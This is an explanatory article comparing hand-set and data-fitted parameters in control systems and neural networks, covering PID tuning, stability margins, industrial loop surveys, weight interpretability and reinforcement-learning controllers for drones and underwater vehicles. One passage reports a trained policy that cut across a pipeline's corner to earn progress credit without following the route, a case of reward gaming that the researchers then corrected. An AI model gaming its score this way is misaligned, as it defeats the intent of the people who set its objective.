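# Hand-Set and Data-Fitted Parameters in Control Systems and Machine Learning

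## What does it mean to set a parameter by hand or to fit it from data?

A parameter is a number inside an automatic system that helps determine which output the system gives for a given input. The most common kind of industrial control loop has three parameters, and a large language model has billions. Engineers set some parameters by hand, using calculation, rules of thumb, or trial and error. Other parameters are fitted by a procedure that adjusts them to make an error on recorded data as small, or a score in simulation as high, as it can. Control engineers have long set parameters mainly by hand, while machine learning consists largely of fitting them. Both methods are now used in factories, aircraft, robots and cooling plants, sometimes inside one machine. The choice between them affects whether anyone can predict what the system will do, whether an outsider can check it, and whether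 the people who run it understand it.

How transparent a system is does not depend only on whether its parameters were set by hand or fitted from data. You can see this even in a system with a single parameter.

### A tank with one parameter

Take a water tank whose level should stay at a set mark. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois, which use the flush toilet as their example, give the standard vocabulary. The tank is the plant, meaning the physical process under control. A sensor measures the level, an actuator (here a valve) changes it, and the controller turns the measurement into a command for the valve. The error, e, is the set level minus the measured level, so a positive error means that the tank is too low. The simplest controller with a graded response multiplies the error by a fixed number K, the gain, to get the command u:

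u = K e

Engineers call this proportional control, and James Watt's steam-engine governor of 1788 already worked that way. Suppose that a command u raises the level by bu in one time step, where b is the strength of the valve, and that a negative command drains water. Then the error at the next step is

e(next) = e − bu = (1 − bK) e

The controller and plant now form a closed loop, which a Caltech textbook page describes in terms of systems that influence each other. The command changes the level, and the new level changes the next command. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − bK). With b = 0.5 and K = 1, an error of 8 cm shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With b = 1 and K = 3, the factor is −2, so the level overshoots the target and the error doubles in size at every step. The loop settles only if bK is between 0 and 2. Its stability margin is how far the real b can differ from the engineer's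 assumed value before bK leaves that range.

An engineer who believes b is about 1 may reason that one step should remove the whole error and so set K = 1, which makes K a hand-set parameter.

Now suppose that nobody chooses K. An experienced operator has been working the valve by hand, and a log holds three of the operator's actions: at errors of 1, 2 and 3, the commands were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0. The method of least squares picks the K that makes the squared differences between Ke and the logged commands add up to as little as possible:

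S(K) = (1.1 − K)² + (1.9 − 2K)² + (3.0 − 3K)²

Setting the derivative of S to zero gives

K = (1 × 1.1 + 2 × 1.9 + 3 × 3.0) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 13.9 / 14 ≈ 0.99

With b = 1, the hand-set controller removes the error in one step, and the fitted one leaves 0.7% of it, a difference nobody watching the tank could see. Each controller consists of one number used in the same way, and the same formula predicts how both behave. Fitting alone therefore does not explain why some fitted systems are hard to understand.

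The tank is a simple case of a general method. In *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) fit a matrix of gains to an expert's logged states and actions. Their closed-loop equation reduces to the one above when the plant has one state and one valve. They warn that gains fitted from few demonstrations often fail to stabilise the plant. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) models the expert's command as gain times state plus random noise, but concedes that a linear rule is in general too simple for human behaviour.

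The two values of K have different origins, though you can't tell this from the numbers alone. The engineer chose 1 based on a belief about the valve. The fitted 0.99 depends on what one operator happened to do, and if that operator had been timid and reacted half as strongly, the fit would have returned about 0.5.

K can also be computed, without anyone choosing it directly or fitting it to examples. The engineer writes down how the tank responds and chooses penalties for error and for working the valve, and an optimiser derives the gain with the lowest average penalty. For plants like this one, the calculation is the linear quadratic regulator. With b = 1 and equal penalties, the formula that Palan and colleagues reproduce gives a K of about 0.62. If the penalty for working the valve is a tenth as large, K rises to about 0.92.

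### From one gain to a network of weights

A neural network also turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding, only many times over. It does so in layers. Each unit in a layer, a neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function g. In the notation of *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019), slightly simplified, a network with one hidden layer is

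f(x) = W₂ g(W₁x + c₁) + c₂

where the tables of numbers W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and c₁ and c₂ hold the constants. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. To fit all these numbers, engineers choose a loss: a formula that scores how far the outputs lie from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. The sum S(K) above, divided by three, is a loss.

For one gain, a line of algebra finds the minimum. For a large network no such shortcut exists, and engineers use gradient descent, which works by repeated small corrections. It works on the tank too. Start with K = 0. For each log entry, take the shortfall (the logged command minus Ke), multiply it by the error, add up the three products, and raise K by a thirtieth of the total. K goes from 0 to 0.46, then 0.71, then 0.84, and after ten rounds it stands at 0.991, close to the exact 0.993. In a network the same correction applies to every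 weight at once:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The slope measures how the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly, and η is a small step size that an engineer sets by hand. The computer repeats this over the training examples, often very many times, until the loss nearly stops falling.

The designer of a network lays out millions of weights, but nobody decides what a given weight is for at any point in this procedure. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise explains that people design the rules for training the company's models, while the specific behaviours emerge from the adjustment of billions of weights. The tank's gain, by contrast, had a meaning before it had a value, because the engineer wrote u = Ke first and then used least squares to find K.

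A small network for the tank can reproduce the hand-set controller exactly. It has two hidden neurons and no constants, and its function g passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1, so the command is u = e for every error. If the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are changed to 2 and 0.5, and the second's to −10 and −0.1, the command is still u = e for every error, but no weight in the network equals the controller's gain of 1.

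*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that scaling a neuron's incoming weights and constant up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, as does reordering the neurons in a layer. Scaling works only for some activation functions. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for sigmoid and tanh, the common S-shaped ones, while reordering works for all. Reordering alone gives a hidden layer of ten distinct neurons 3,628,800 arrangements that compute the same function.

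Because of these symmetries, a weight means nothing in isolation. Large networks are hard to read because each output depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many outputs. The symmetries alone don't cause this difficulty, since anyone can multiply 2 by 0.5 in the tiny network and recover the gain for a low tank.

Researchers can measure how bad this gets. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights in four small language models. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write short rules describing those places. One weight in a model of Python code mattered at the words "import" and "from". A rule counted only if, on new text, restoring the weight just where the rule applied recovered at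 least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

In two ordinary, dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the strictest version of the test. In two sparse models, whose training had forced about 98 to 99% of the weights to zero, 15.0% and 9.6% of the remaining weights passed. The model at 0.4% had scored 12% on the text from which the rules came, so the checks on fresh text mattered a great deal. The rules could describe only a word and its near neighbours, so a weight with a subtler role would have failed, and a pass shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even so, weights that fit a one-line description, as K does, seem to be rare in an ordinary network.

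Training set the values in all four of those models, and one sparse and one dense model shared the same architecture and the same collection of stories, so where the values came from cannot explain the gap between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in parts of a network larger than a single weight. They looked for the smallest part that could still do a simple task, and in sparse models it was roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar training loss.

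### Two distinctions

Everyday use of the terms "engineered" and "learned" conflates two separate properties of a system's parameters. The first is the source of their values: a person chose them, an optimiser computed them from a stated model and stated costs, or a procedure fitted them to data or simulated experience. The second is how many parameters there are and how the outputs depend on them. A system may have a few parameters, each with a name and a specific function, or many, with every output depending on a large share of them. Both kinds of system exist with parameters from each of the three sources.

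| Source of the values | Few and named | Many and shared |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | A PID loop: three gains, which weigh the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change | A hand-written set of thousands of interacting rules and thresholds |
| Computed | The tank gain of 0.62, from stated costs | A large table of computed costs, as in aircraft collision avoidance |
| Fitted | The tank gain of 0.99, or PID gains that an automatic tuner found | A neural network |

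Hand-written rules and trained networks differ only by degree in how well people can understand them. The author of a rule set could usually have explained the purpose of each line when writing it, whereas the individual weights in a trained network never had a purpose. But when enough rules override and trigger one another, a reader who knows the purpose of every line still can't tell what the whole set will do.

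Standard terminology does not cleanly separate how a system is arranged from where its contents came from. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) contrasts symbolic AI, which works by explicitly defined rules, with subsymbolic AI, which uses an implicit encoding that can come from experience or raw data. The fitted tank gain has features of both, because it is explicit but came from experience. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues (2023) that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim discuss, produces the reverse case. It compiles a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The resulting network has no fitted weights, and people can interpret it because they know the program it came from.

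### Predictability, auditability and operators' understanding

The word "transparent" tends to cover several things people want from a control system, including readability. Three of them need separate definitions.

Predictability is the degree to which someone can correctly say what a system will do before it runs. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee behind the vocabulary standard, reproduces the official definition of it as a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". For the tank, this can mean predicting every future value, since the error after n steps is (1 − bK)ⁿ times the initial error. For a system that writes text, forecasting each word is infeasible and not very useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) therefore defines predictability by how far people can anticipate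 key "validity indicators", such as performance or safety. Anyone who claims that a system is predictable has to specify what is to be predicted and under what conditions.

A system is auditable if it can be independently evaluated against standards fixed in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes in this evaluation the development, testing and maintenance processes and the records they leave, and it distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. The US government's definition of an AI audit, in NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, likewise covers performance, process or both. By this measure, the fitted tank gain can be more auditable than the hand-set one. An auditor with the three log entries can recompute the fitted gain, 13.9/14, by hand. If the engineer who set K = 1 has retired and left no notes, the auditor can test how the controller performs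 but can only guess why the gain is 1.

Operators' understanding is the ability of the people who run or supervise a system to say, from what they know and can see while it is running, what it will do next and when it will stop doing its job. Explainability, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, is a property of the system: its capacity to express the important factors behind a result in a form that humans can understand. A system can have this property even if a particular operator does not understand it. The European Commission's expert group on AI came closer to this idea of operators' understanding in its 2019 guidelines, which Verma and colleagues quote, with the requirement that people "must be informed of the system's capabilities and limitations", though people can be informed without understanding. An operator may have K = 1 and the formula printed on a card above the desk and still not foresee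 that, after a maintenance crew fits a valve two and a half times as strong, the factor becomes −1.5 and the level swings further past the mark at every step.

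## How do engineers choose a controller's settings, and how well does it go?

No value of K lets the tank's proportional controller hold the level at the mark while water is steadily drawn off. Suppose a tap removes 2 cm of water in every time step. With b = 1 and K = 1, the level settles 2 cm below the mark, because the valve opens only when there is an error. Doubling K would halve the shortfall, but bK would then be 2 and the level would never stop swinging.

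Most industrial controllers get round this with two further terms. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) computes its command as

u = K × (e + (1/Ti) ∫ e dt + Td de/dt)

Here ∫ e dt is the error accumulated over time, and de/dt is the error's rate of change. The engineer sets three numbers: the gain K, the integral time Ti and the derivative time Td.

The proportional term reacts to the present error. The integral term keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only where the error is zero. In the leaking tank, it ends up holding the valve open just enough to replace the lost 2 cm and keep the level on the mark. Under a constant error, the integral term takes a time Ti to grow as large as the proportional term. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing. When the level is rising quickly towards the mark, this term starts to close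 the valve early, which limits the overshoot. It also reacts to measurement noise, so engineers keep it small or leave it out when the signal is noisy.

### Raising the gain until the loop oscillates

The best-known method for choosing the three numbers comes from Ziegler and Nichols (1942), in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*. Both men worked for Taylor Instrument Companies, which made controllers, and wrote for engineers who had no time to work through the mathematics. Their controllers ran on compressed air and recorded the measurement with a pen on a chart.

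The engineer first switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises K in steps, giving the loop a small disturbance each time. At low gains the resulting oscillation dies away, and at high gains it grows. In between lies the ultimate gain, at which the oscillation keeps a constant size. The engineer notes that gain and the period of the oscillation, and then sets

K = 0.6 × ultimate gain

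Ti = period / 2

Td = period / 8

If the loop oscillates steadily at a gain of 10 with a period of 8 seconds, the settings are K = 6, Ti = 4 seconds and Td = 1 second.

The constants are compromises that the two engineers found by experience. With the proportional term alone, a high gain gives long oscillations and a low gain leaves a large offset like the 2 cm in the tank. They judged that a good balance for most applications was a gain at which each swing is a quarter the size of the one before, which turned out to be about half the ultimate gain. Adding the integral term makes a loop less stable, so they lowered the factor to 0.45. The derivative term makes it more stable again, so they raised the factor to 0.6. Their paper illustrates this on a single test process, for which they preferred a gain of 9 in their units to the 6 that their rule would have given. They remarked that good values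 generally lay between 0.6 and 1 times the ultimate gain.

The tank shows why the procedure works without a model of the plant. When bK is 2, each step reverses the error's sign without changing its size, so the tank's ultimate gain is 2/b. Half of that is 1/b, the K that removes the whole error in one step. An engineer can therefore find this K without knowing b, by finding the gain at which the error oscillates steadily and halving it.

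Some plants have no ultimate gain. Pachner, Otta and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection*, prove that one exists for a common type of industrial process, a chain of gradual lags with some dead time (a wait before the plant reacts at all). But a plant with one gradual lag and no dead time stays stable however high the gain.

Engineers no longer treat the 1942 numbers as final. Course notes from the University of Utah describe them as initial settings that can be fine-tuned. Myke King, who writes a series on process control for *The Chemical Engineer*, says the method has been out of date for about 50 years. He points out that Ziegler and Nichols tested their rules by disturbing the process, and that the same settings are far too aggressive when an operator changes the target. Engineers today also would not call a loop well tuned if each swing were still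 a quarter the size of the one before.

Engineers can also make mistakes when they follow the recipe by hand. *Tuning the MAPS Adaptive Secondary Mirror* (2024) is a team's own account of tuning a telescope mirror, a thin sheet of glass that 336 magnetic actuators bend into shape, each under its own PID loop. For one actuator, the team found an ultimate gain of 250 and a period of half a millisecond, from which the rule gave an integral gain, K/Ti, of 600,000 per second. The team multiplied that by an error of 5 micrometres, got a correction of 3 metres, and concluded that the method could not work. But an integral is error multiplied by time, and one cycle of this controller lasts 10 microseconds, so the first integral correction is 0.03 mm, compared with 0.75 mm from the proportional term. The rule may still have suited the mirror badly, because noise made the onset of oscillation hard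 to see, but this calculation doesn't show that. The trade article *ziegler nichols tuning rules and limitations* warns against this kind of mistake, stressing that the period and the gains have to be in the units that the particular controller uses.

The same team had earlier tuned only the proportional gains, raising each a little at a time until oscillation began. This took about 15 minutes per actuator, or about 84 hours for a full set of 336. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, though the mirror did not settle noticeably faster. Before that, every actuator had run on the same default values, and nobody knew whether those were appropriate or even safe for the glass. All of the controller's settings were hand-set, but the team could not have explained some of them. It coloured a picture of the settings screen to show which settings it understood fully, which in concept, and which only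 to a limited extent, and it left the last two groups at their defaults.

### One set of gains for several conditions

Ziegler and Nichols noticed that a controller perfectly adjusted for one load could start oscillating at another. They suggested tuning for the most difficult load and accepting slow control at the easy ones. They also mentioned valves with a flow characteristic shaped to offset some of the effect of changing load mechanically.

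Gain scheduling is a more flexible approach. The engineer tunes the loop separately for several operating conditions and stores the gains in a table. The controller then measures the current condition and looks up the matching gains. Suppose the tank's valve has a strength b of 0.5 when the supply pressure is low and 2 when it is high. A single K must stay below 1 or the loop fails at high pressure. With K = 0.5, the controller removes the whole error in one step at high pressure but only a quarter of it per step at low pressure. A schedule with K = 2 for low pressure and K = 0.5 for high pressure makes bK equal to 1 at both pressures, so the controller removes the whole error in one step at either.

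This suits aircraft, because a given movement of a control surface has more effect at high speed. The table stays fixed in service, whereas adaptive controllers adjust their gains in flight. An engineer can still read every entry and say what it is for, but the loop now depends on one more measurement. If the tank's pressure gauge sticks at "low" while the real pressure is high, the controller uses K = 2 with b = 2, and the error triples in size at every step.

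### What a designer can know from the settings

With b = 0.5 and K = 1, bK is a quarter of its limit of 2, so the valve could become four times as strong before the loop failed. Engineers call this factor of 4 the gain margin and often quote it in decibels, here 12 dB. If the real tank behaves like the formula, the margin is the same for every starting level, and the designer can calculate it before running the controller.

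The gain margin depends on the plant as well as on K. With K = 1, the margin is 4 for a valve of strength 0.5 and 2 for a valve of strength 1, and there is no margin for a valve of strength 2. The oscillation test finds the ultimate gain, and dividing that by the gain in use gives the gain margin. A proportional controller set at half the ultimate gain therefore has a margin of 2.

Delay can also destabilise a loop. Suppose b = 1 and K = 1 again, but the level reading arrives one step late. If the level has been 8 cm low for some time, the next errors are 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, and this cycle repeats for ever. If bK is halved to 0.5, the loop stays stable with readings two steps old, but not three.

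The phase margin expresses this tolerance as an angle, with one full oscillation counting as 360 degrees. It is the extra lag that would make an oscillation sustain itself, measured at the frequency where a swing passes once around the loop without changing size. For bK = 1 the phase margin is 60 degrees, or one step of a six-step cycle. For bK = 0.5 it is about 76 degrees.

The linear quadratic regulator, the source of the tank's computed gain of 0.62, largely takes care of stability margins automatically. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, the loop in its standard form stays stable if the gain falls to half its intended value or rises without limit, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. This guarantee assumes that the controller can measure everything relevant about the plant's state. Usually it cannot, because a sensor may report position but not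 speed, for example. Designers then add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing quantities from the model, the available measurements and assumed noise levels. The combination is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. *Control System Design* lists its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models are often available.

Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG has no guaranteed margins, which settled the open question of whether it inherits the regulator's. His counterexample is a plant with two internal quantities and one sensor. The designer chooses two numbers, the penalty on error and the assumed strength of the disturbances. If both are 60, Doyle's formulas imply that the loop becomes unstable as soon as the actuator is 1% stronger than modeled. Larger values reduce this margin further, and no positive values raise it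 above 6.25%.

The optimiser found the best gains for the plant and costs it was given, but those costs included no penalty for fragility. Many LQG designs do have decent margins, and Doyle himself suggested improving them by adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. But he ruled out relying on optimality alone, so designers have to check each LQG controller's margins separately, as they would for hand-set gains.

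### How industrial loops perform

Such a check needs either a model or a test on the running plant, and models are scarce in industry. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (2002), Desborough and Miller estimated that models existed for far fewer than 1% of the processes under basic automatic control. Both worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems, and their paper describes what a product for monitoring control loops should do. In a Honeywell survey of about 11,600 controllers at 18 sites, 97% of the loops used PID. Pachner and colleagues still relied on that figure in 2026.

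Desborough and Miller also reported how well 26,000 PID controllers were working:

| Class | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

An algorithm sorted the loops by comparing each one's variability with the lowest that any feedback controller could have achieved, and combining the result with a measure of oscillation. Honeywell adjusted the criteria for flow, pressure, level and other measurements, and refined them after feedback from industry. The algorithm generally rated loops fair or poor if they were unacceptably slow or oscillating.

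Many tanks exist to absorb surges, so that the flow out stays smooth while the flow in varies. The algorithm rated every level loop as if this were its purpose, and lowered a controller's rating for passing too much variation on to the outflow. A controller that held the level exactly at its target, as the one in the tank example is meant to do, could therefore have been rated "poor".

"Open loop" means the controller was not acting on its measurement. A controller counted as open loop if, for more than 30% of the recorded period, an operator had it in manual mode or its output was stuck at a limit. Some of these controllers were working as intended, such as one for a bypass flow that the plant uses only during start-up. But many of those in manual mode were obsolete or could not return to automatic because of a problem in operating the process. Half of the closed-loop controllers were acceptable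 or excellent.

Later figures look better. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights into control loop*, used data from 116 plants and found that 14% of controllers were outside their normal mode most of the time, another 20% needed tuning, and 25% had only "fair" settings. In 1993, David Ender, president of Techmation, had claimed that over 30% of controllers ran in manual mode and 65% were badly tuned or deliberately detuned to hide other faults. Nash contrasts his findings with these earlier claims, which he calls anecdotal.

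There has probably been some improvement, but these numbers cannot measure it. Nash is president of Control Station, which sells monitoring software, and his 116 plants had all bought it. Desborough and Miller would count a controller that spent 40% of its time in manual as open loop, but Nash would not include it in his 14%. They also measured quality differently. Nash used the distance between a controller's settings and the range his company's software recommended, whereas the Honeywell algorithm scored the loop's behavior. A well-tuned controller attached to a sticking valve could therefore score well on Nash's measure but poorly on Honeywell's.

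There is less information on how engineers choose settings. King reports a 2019 survey in which only 19% of engineers used any of the several hundred published tuning methods, and many still relied on trial and error. Pachner and colleagues write that most loops are tuned by inspection, but they cite no survey, and their paper describes one of several automatic tuners meant to replace the practice. Control Station's *Company Videos* page cites the company's own 2019 survey, in which 27% of practitioners tuned their controllers at least once a year. The main reasons for not doing so were a lack of training and software that was hard to use. The company has a commercial interest in both findings because it operates in that market.

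Engineers leave some controllers untuned. In *Tune Your PID Loops!*, Sam Dhaliwal recalls visiting a newly commissioned plant where the contractor had tuned only 10% of the controllers. The rest ran on the control system's default values, which he has since learned is quite common. When he asks people who looks after tuning at their site, some name a department and others don't know. Default values are literally hand-set parameters, but they were chosen by someone who had never seen the plant.

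Lack of time explains part of this. Desborough and Miller put the typical load at 200 to 400 controllers per control engineer, and many plants had no dedicated control engineer. King gives the example of a fired heater that takes about 30 minutes to settle after each change, so tuning it properly by trial and error would take several days. Even at two days per loop, one engineer would need 600 working days to tune 300 loops. King writes that in practice the engineer stops when the result is acceptable.

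Better tuning would not have fixed most of the bad loops, according to the people who maintain them. In 1998 Honeywell interviewed more than twenty managers, engineers and technicians at eight customer sites and concluded, from their impressions rather than a count of repairs, that tuning resolves problems only a small proportion of the time. Desborough and Miller describe one case in which an environmental team checked valves for leaks and tightened the packing around any stem that leaked. Weeks later, operators complained that loops had become sluggish and were oscillating. The controller's three settings had not changed, but the tighter packing was making the stems stick. The control engineer had a technician loosen it again.

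Tuning matters in some cases. At BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, a temperature oscillation in one reactor had spread through much of a processing unit and kept an optimiser from running safely. A review found that four key PID controllers were poorly tuned. Throughput rose after engineers retuned them, updated some models and changed temperature limits, so it is not known how much of the gain came from the tuning.

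Desborough and Miller also describe what can happen when one operator changes a setting and the next isn't told. They call the scenario typical, but it is not a recorded incident. A night operator changes a controller's gain while the plant is running at maximum throughput, which the cooler night air allows. The new gain suits those conditions. In the morning, the day operator, who doesn't know about the change, tries to run the plant in an energy-saving mode, and alarms go off because the measurement is changing too fast. The day operator switches the controller to manual, which steadies the process but wastes energy, and spends the rest of the shift making adjustments by hand.

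To find the cause, the control engineer has to combine information about the operating mode, the loop's behaviour, the alarms, the operator's interventions and the change to the gain. Most control systems keep an event log that would include the gain change. But according to *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025), the long-term archive of plant measurements often doesn't include the PID gains, so engineers have to estimate them from the controller's recorded inputs and outputs.

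## How is a controller fitted from data, and does it outperform a hand-tuned one?

An engineer who tunes a control loop by trial and error changes a setting, watches the plant respond, and keeps the change if the response improved. Reinforcement learning automates this procedure. A program runs a controller many times, scores every run, and adjusts the controller's parameters so that later runs score higher. Most of the runs are simulated, so a bad attempt doesn't damage equipment.

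The method doesn't require a neural network and can fit the tank's single gain. With b = 1, every trial starts with the level 10 cm too low. At each step, the program subtracts the square of the error and the square of the command from the score, which weights error and valve work equally. A gain of 0.2 scores −289, 0.4 scores −181, 0.6 scores −162 and 0.8 scores −171. Finer trials near 0.6 give a best gain of 0.62. The linear quadratic regulator produced the same gain from the same penalties, but it needed a formula for how the tank responds. The program needs only the scores, although whoever built the simulator had to put that formula into it.

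### Training a policy

Engineers usually call a neural-network controller a policy, meaning a rule that maps observations to actions. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, along a moving target path. At each step, the policy receives 21 numbers that give the direction of gravity and the errors in position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. For path following, it also receives the next ten target points. It outputs four numbers: the total thrust and the turning moment about each of three axes.

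Unlike K, the policy's weights can't be found by trying every combination, so the training program adds some randomness to each action and records the rewards that follow. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a run will collect from each situation onwards. The program then adjusts the policy's weights to make an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to less. Each adjustment is a gradient step like the ones that fitted the tank's K to the operator's log. The quadrotor study used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy so that a few lucky runs cannot ruin a policy that already works.

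The simulator ran 4,096 copies of the quadrotor at once. The program updated the weights 750 times, each time after every copy had flown 64 steps. The total of nearly 200 million steps took about half an hour on one graphics card.

To move a policy to hardware, engineers freeze its weights, switch off its randomness, and connect it to the real machine. The simulator never matches that machine exactly, so engineers commonly use domain randomisation during training. For every trial, the simulator draws a new value for an uncertain property, such as the vehicle's mass or motor strength, so a policy that works only for one exact value scores badly.

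### What people still choose by hand

Nobody sets a policy's weights by hand, but people do set the numbers that govern its training. In the quadrotor study, the reward at each moment was

15 exp(−d/δ) − 4 × heading error − 0.05 × velocity error − 0.01 × rotation-rate error

where d is the distance from the target in metres and the heading error is in radians. The tolerance δ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance. With δ = 0.8, a quadrotor 1 m from the target earns 4.3 of the possible 15 points and can earn more by moving a little closer. With δ = 0.1 it earns practically nothing at 1 m, so a beginner would have little to improve on. The small tolerance is useful later, because closing the last 10 cm then raises the reward from 5.5 to 15, compared with 13.2 to 15 under the large one. Kunapuli and colleagues started with 0.8 and halved it three times during training. They found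 this schedule essential for agile flight without a large remaining error.

The coefficients also set how much of one error to accept to avoid another. In the last stage of training, the penalty for being 3 cm off the target is about the same as for pointing 57 degrees in the wrong direction. That may suit the task, but it is a person's judgement, as K = 1 was for the tank. The researchers also chose the size of the network (three layers of 256 units), the range of paths and starting positions, and when to stop training.

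In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) trained policies to steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. Their reward has eight hand-set weights, including 48 for progress along the route, 1 for thruster effort and a penalty of 50 for a collision. It also depends on several distances, such as how far from the pipe the vehicle should stay. Their hand-tuned PID controller for the same vehicle has 18 gains, three of them zero. Learning somewhat reduced the number of hand-set values, but it mainly moved them from the controller into the training.

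Unlike a gain, which sets the command for a given error, a reward coefficient sets only the score, and training may raise that score in ways nobody intended. The pipeline in the underwater study has one right-angled turn, and the original scoring measured progress by the nearest point on the route. In one run, the vehicle cut across diagonally and earned credit for 9.31 m of a 10 m route without ever coming within 1.86 m of the corner. Chin and colleagues changed the scoring so that progress on the second leg counts only after the vehicle has come close to the corner. A faulty reward can be harder to notice than excessive gain in a PID loop, because the score is high, whereas an operator can see the loop's oscillation on a chart.

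### Eight gains against a neural network

The quadrotor study compares the learned controller with a classical geometric controller, which has two loops. The outer loop multiplies the errors in position and velocity by gains to get a desired acceleration. Since a quadrotor can push only along its own axis, that acceleration determines how it has to tilt. The inner loop multiplies the errors in tilt and rotation rate by further gains to get the turning moments. The formulas include the vehicle's mass and inertia, so the design includes a good deal of physics. There are four gains for each of three axes, but the researchers reduced the total from twelve to eight by giving two of the axes the same values. The neural networks had 275,717 parameters, about half of them in the critic, which isn't used in flight.

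Earlier papers had reported that learned policies beat controllers of this kind. Kunapuli and colleagues identified three ways in which such comparisons had favoured learning:

- **Objective.** The training program optimised the policy for a stated score, while a person tuned the classical gains until they seemed good enough.
- **Data.** The policy trained on paths like those in the test, while the classical gains came from hovering.
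- **Future path.** The policy received upcoming target points, while the classical controller ran without the terms that use them.

If the tank's target level is about to rise by 3 cm, a controller given the future path can open the valve in advance, while one without it can respond only after a 3 cm error appears. Engineers call the advance command feedforward.

The study's survey suggests that the first bias was the most common. It lists four papers that tested a learned policy against a classical controller, and in all four only the policy had been optimised for the objective. In one of them, the policy also had an advantage in training paths and future information. In the other three, neither the policy nor the controller had these.

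To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned the eight gains with Optuna, an automatic optimiser, using the policy's reward function and the same family of curved paths. They gave both controllers the next ten target points. The vehicle was a quadrotor with a rigid arm, which had to keep the tip of the arm on the path. These were the average position errors over 1,000 simulated flights for each version:

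| Controller | How its parameters got their values | Future path | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | Trained on curved paths | No | 0.406 m |
| Geometric, with an added integral term | Optimised on curved paths | No | 0.350 m |
| Geometric | Optimised on curved paths | No | 0.318 m |
| Geometric | Hand-tuned | Yes | 0.167 m |
| Geometric | Optimised while hovering | Yes | 0.153 m |
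| Geometric | Optimised on curved paths | Yes | 0.136 m |
| Neural policy | Trained on curved paths | Yes | 0.117 m |

When both controllers receive the future path, their errors differ by 2 cm. If only the policy receives it, learning appears to cut the error by almost two thirds, from 0.318 m to 0.117 m. Adding the future path reduced the classical controller's error by 18 cm, while optimising its gains reduced it by only 3 cm. The policy relied on the future path even more, and had the largest error in the table without it.

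An optimiser fitted the eight gains of the best classical controller by raising a score on simulated flights. The final comparison is therefore between a few named parameters and a great many shared ones, all of them fitted. Only the comparison between hand-tuned and optimised gains in the same formulas isolates the effect of how the values were chosen. Optimising the gains reduced the error by about a fifth, from 16.7 to 13.6 cm, and raised the average reward from 13.5 to 13.8 out of 15. The policy's reward was 13.6, so even the hand-tuned controller, once given the future path, nearly matched it.

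Averaging the error over a whole flight combines recovery from a bad start with accuracy afterwards. The policy recovered faster but settled slightly off the path, while the geometric controller took longer but its error then went to zero. The comparison therefore depends on flight length, and longer test flights would favour the geometric controller. The policy settled off the path even though the reward in the last stage of training deducted 1.4 of the 15 points for an offset of just 1 cm.

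The result also depended on the vehicle. Without the arm, the policy did better on average than the geometric controller in position error (0.119 m against 0.158 m), heading and reward. The paper concludes that geometric control earns a higher reward, but its results show this only for the vehicle with the arm.

The policy and the geometric controller differed most when the vehicle had to catch thrown balls. With two seconds to reach the ball, both caught nearly all of them. With 1.1 seconds, the policy caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37%. With 0.8 seconds, the policy caught 65% and the geometric controller 30%. The geometric controller works with the position of the vehicle's centre of mass, not the tip of the arm, but this doesn't fully explain its failures, because a second policy with the same limitation caught 75% at 1.1 seconds. The researchers suspect that the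 division into two loops limits the geometric controller when the vehicle has to move very quickly.

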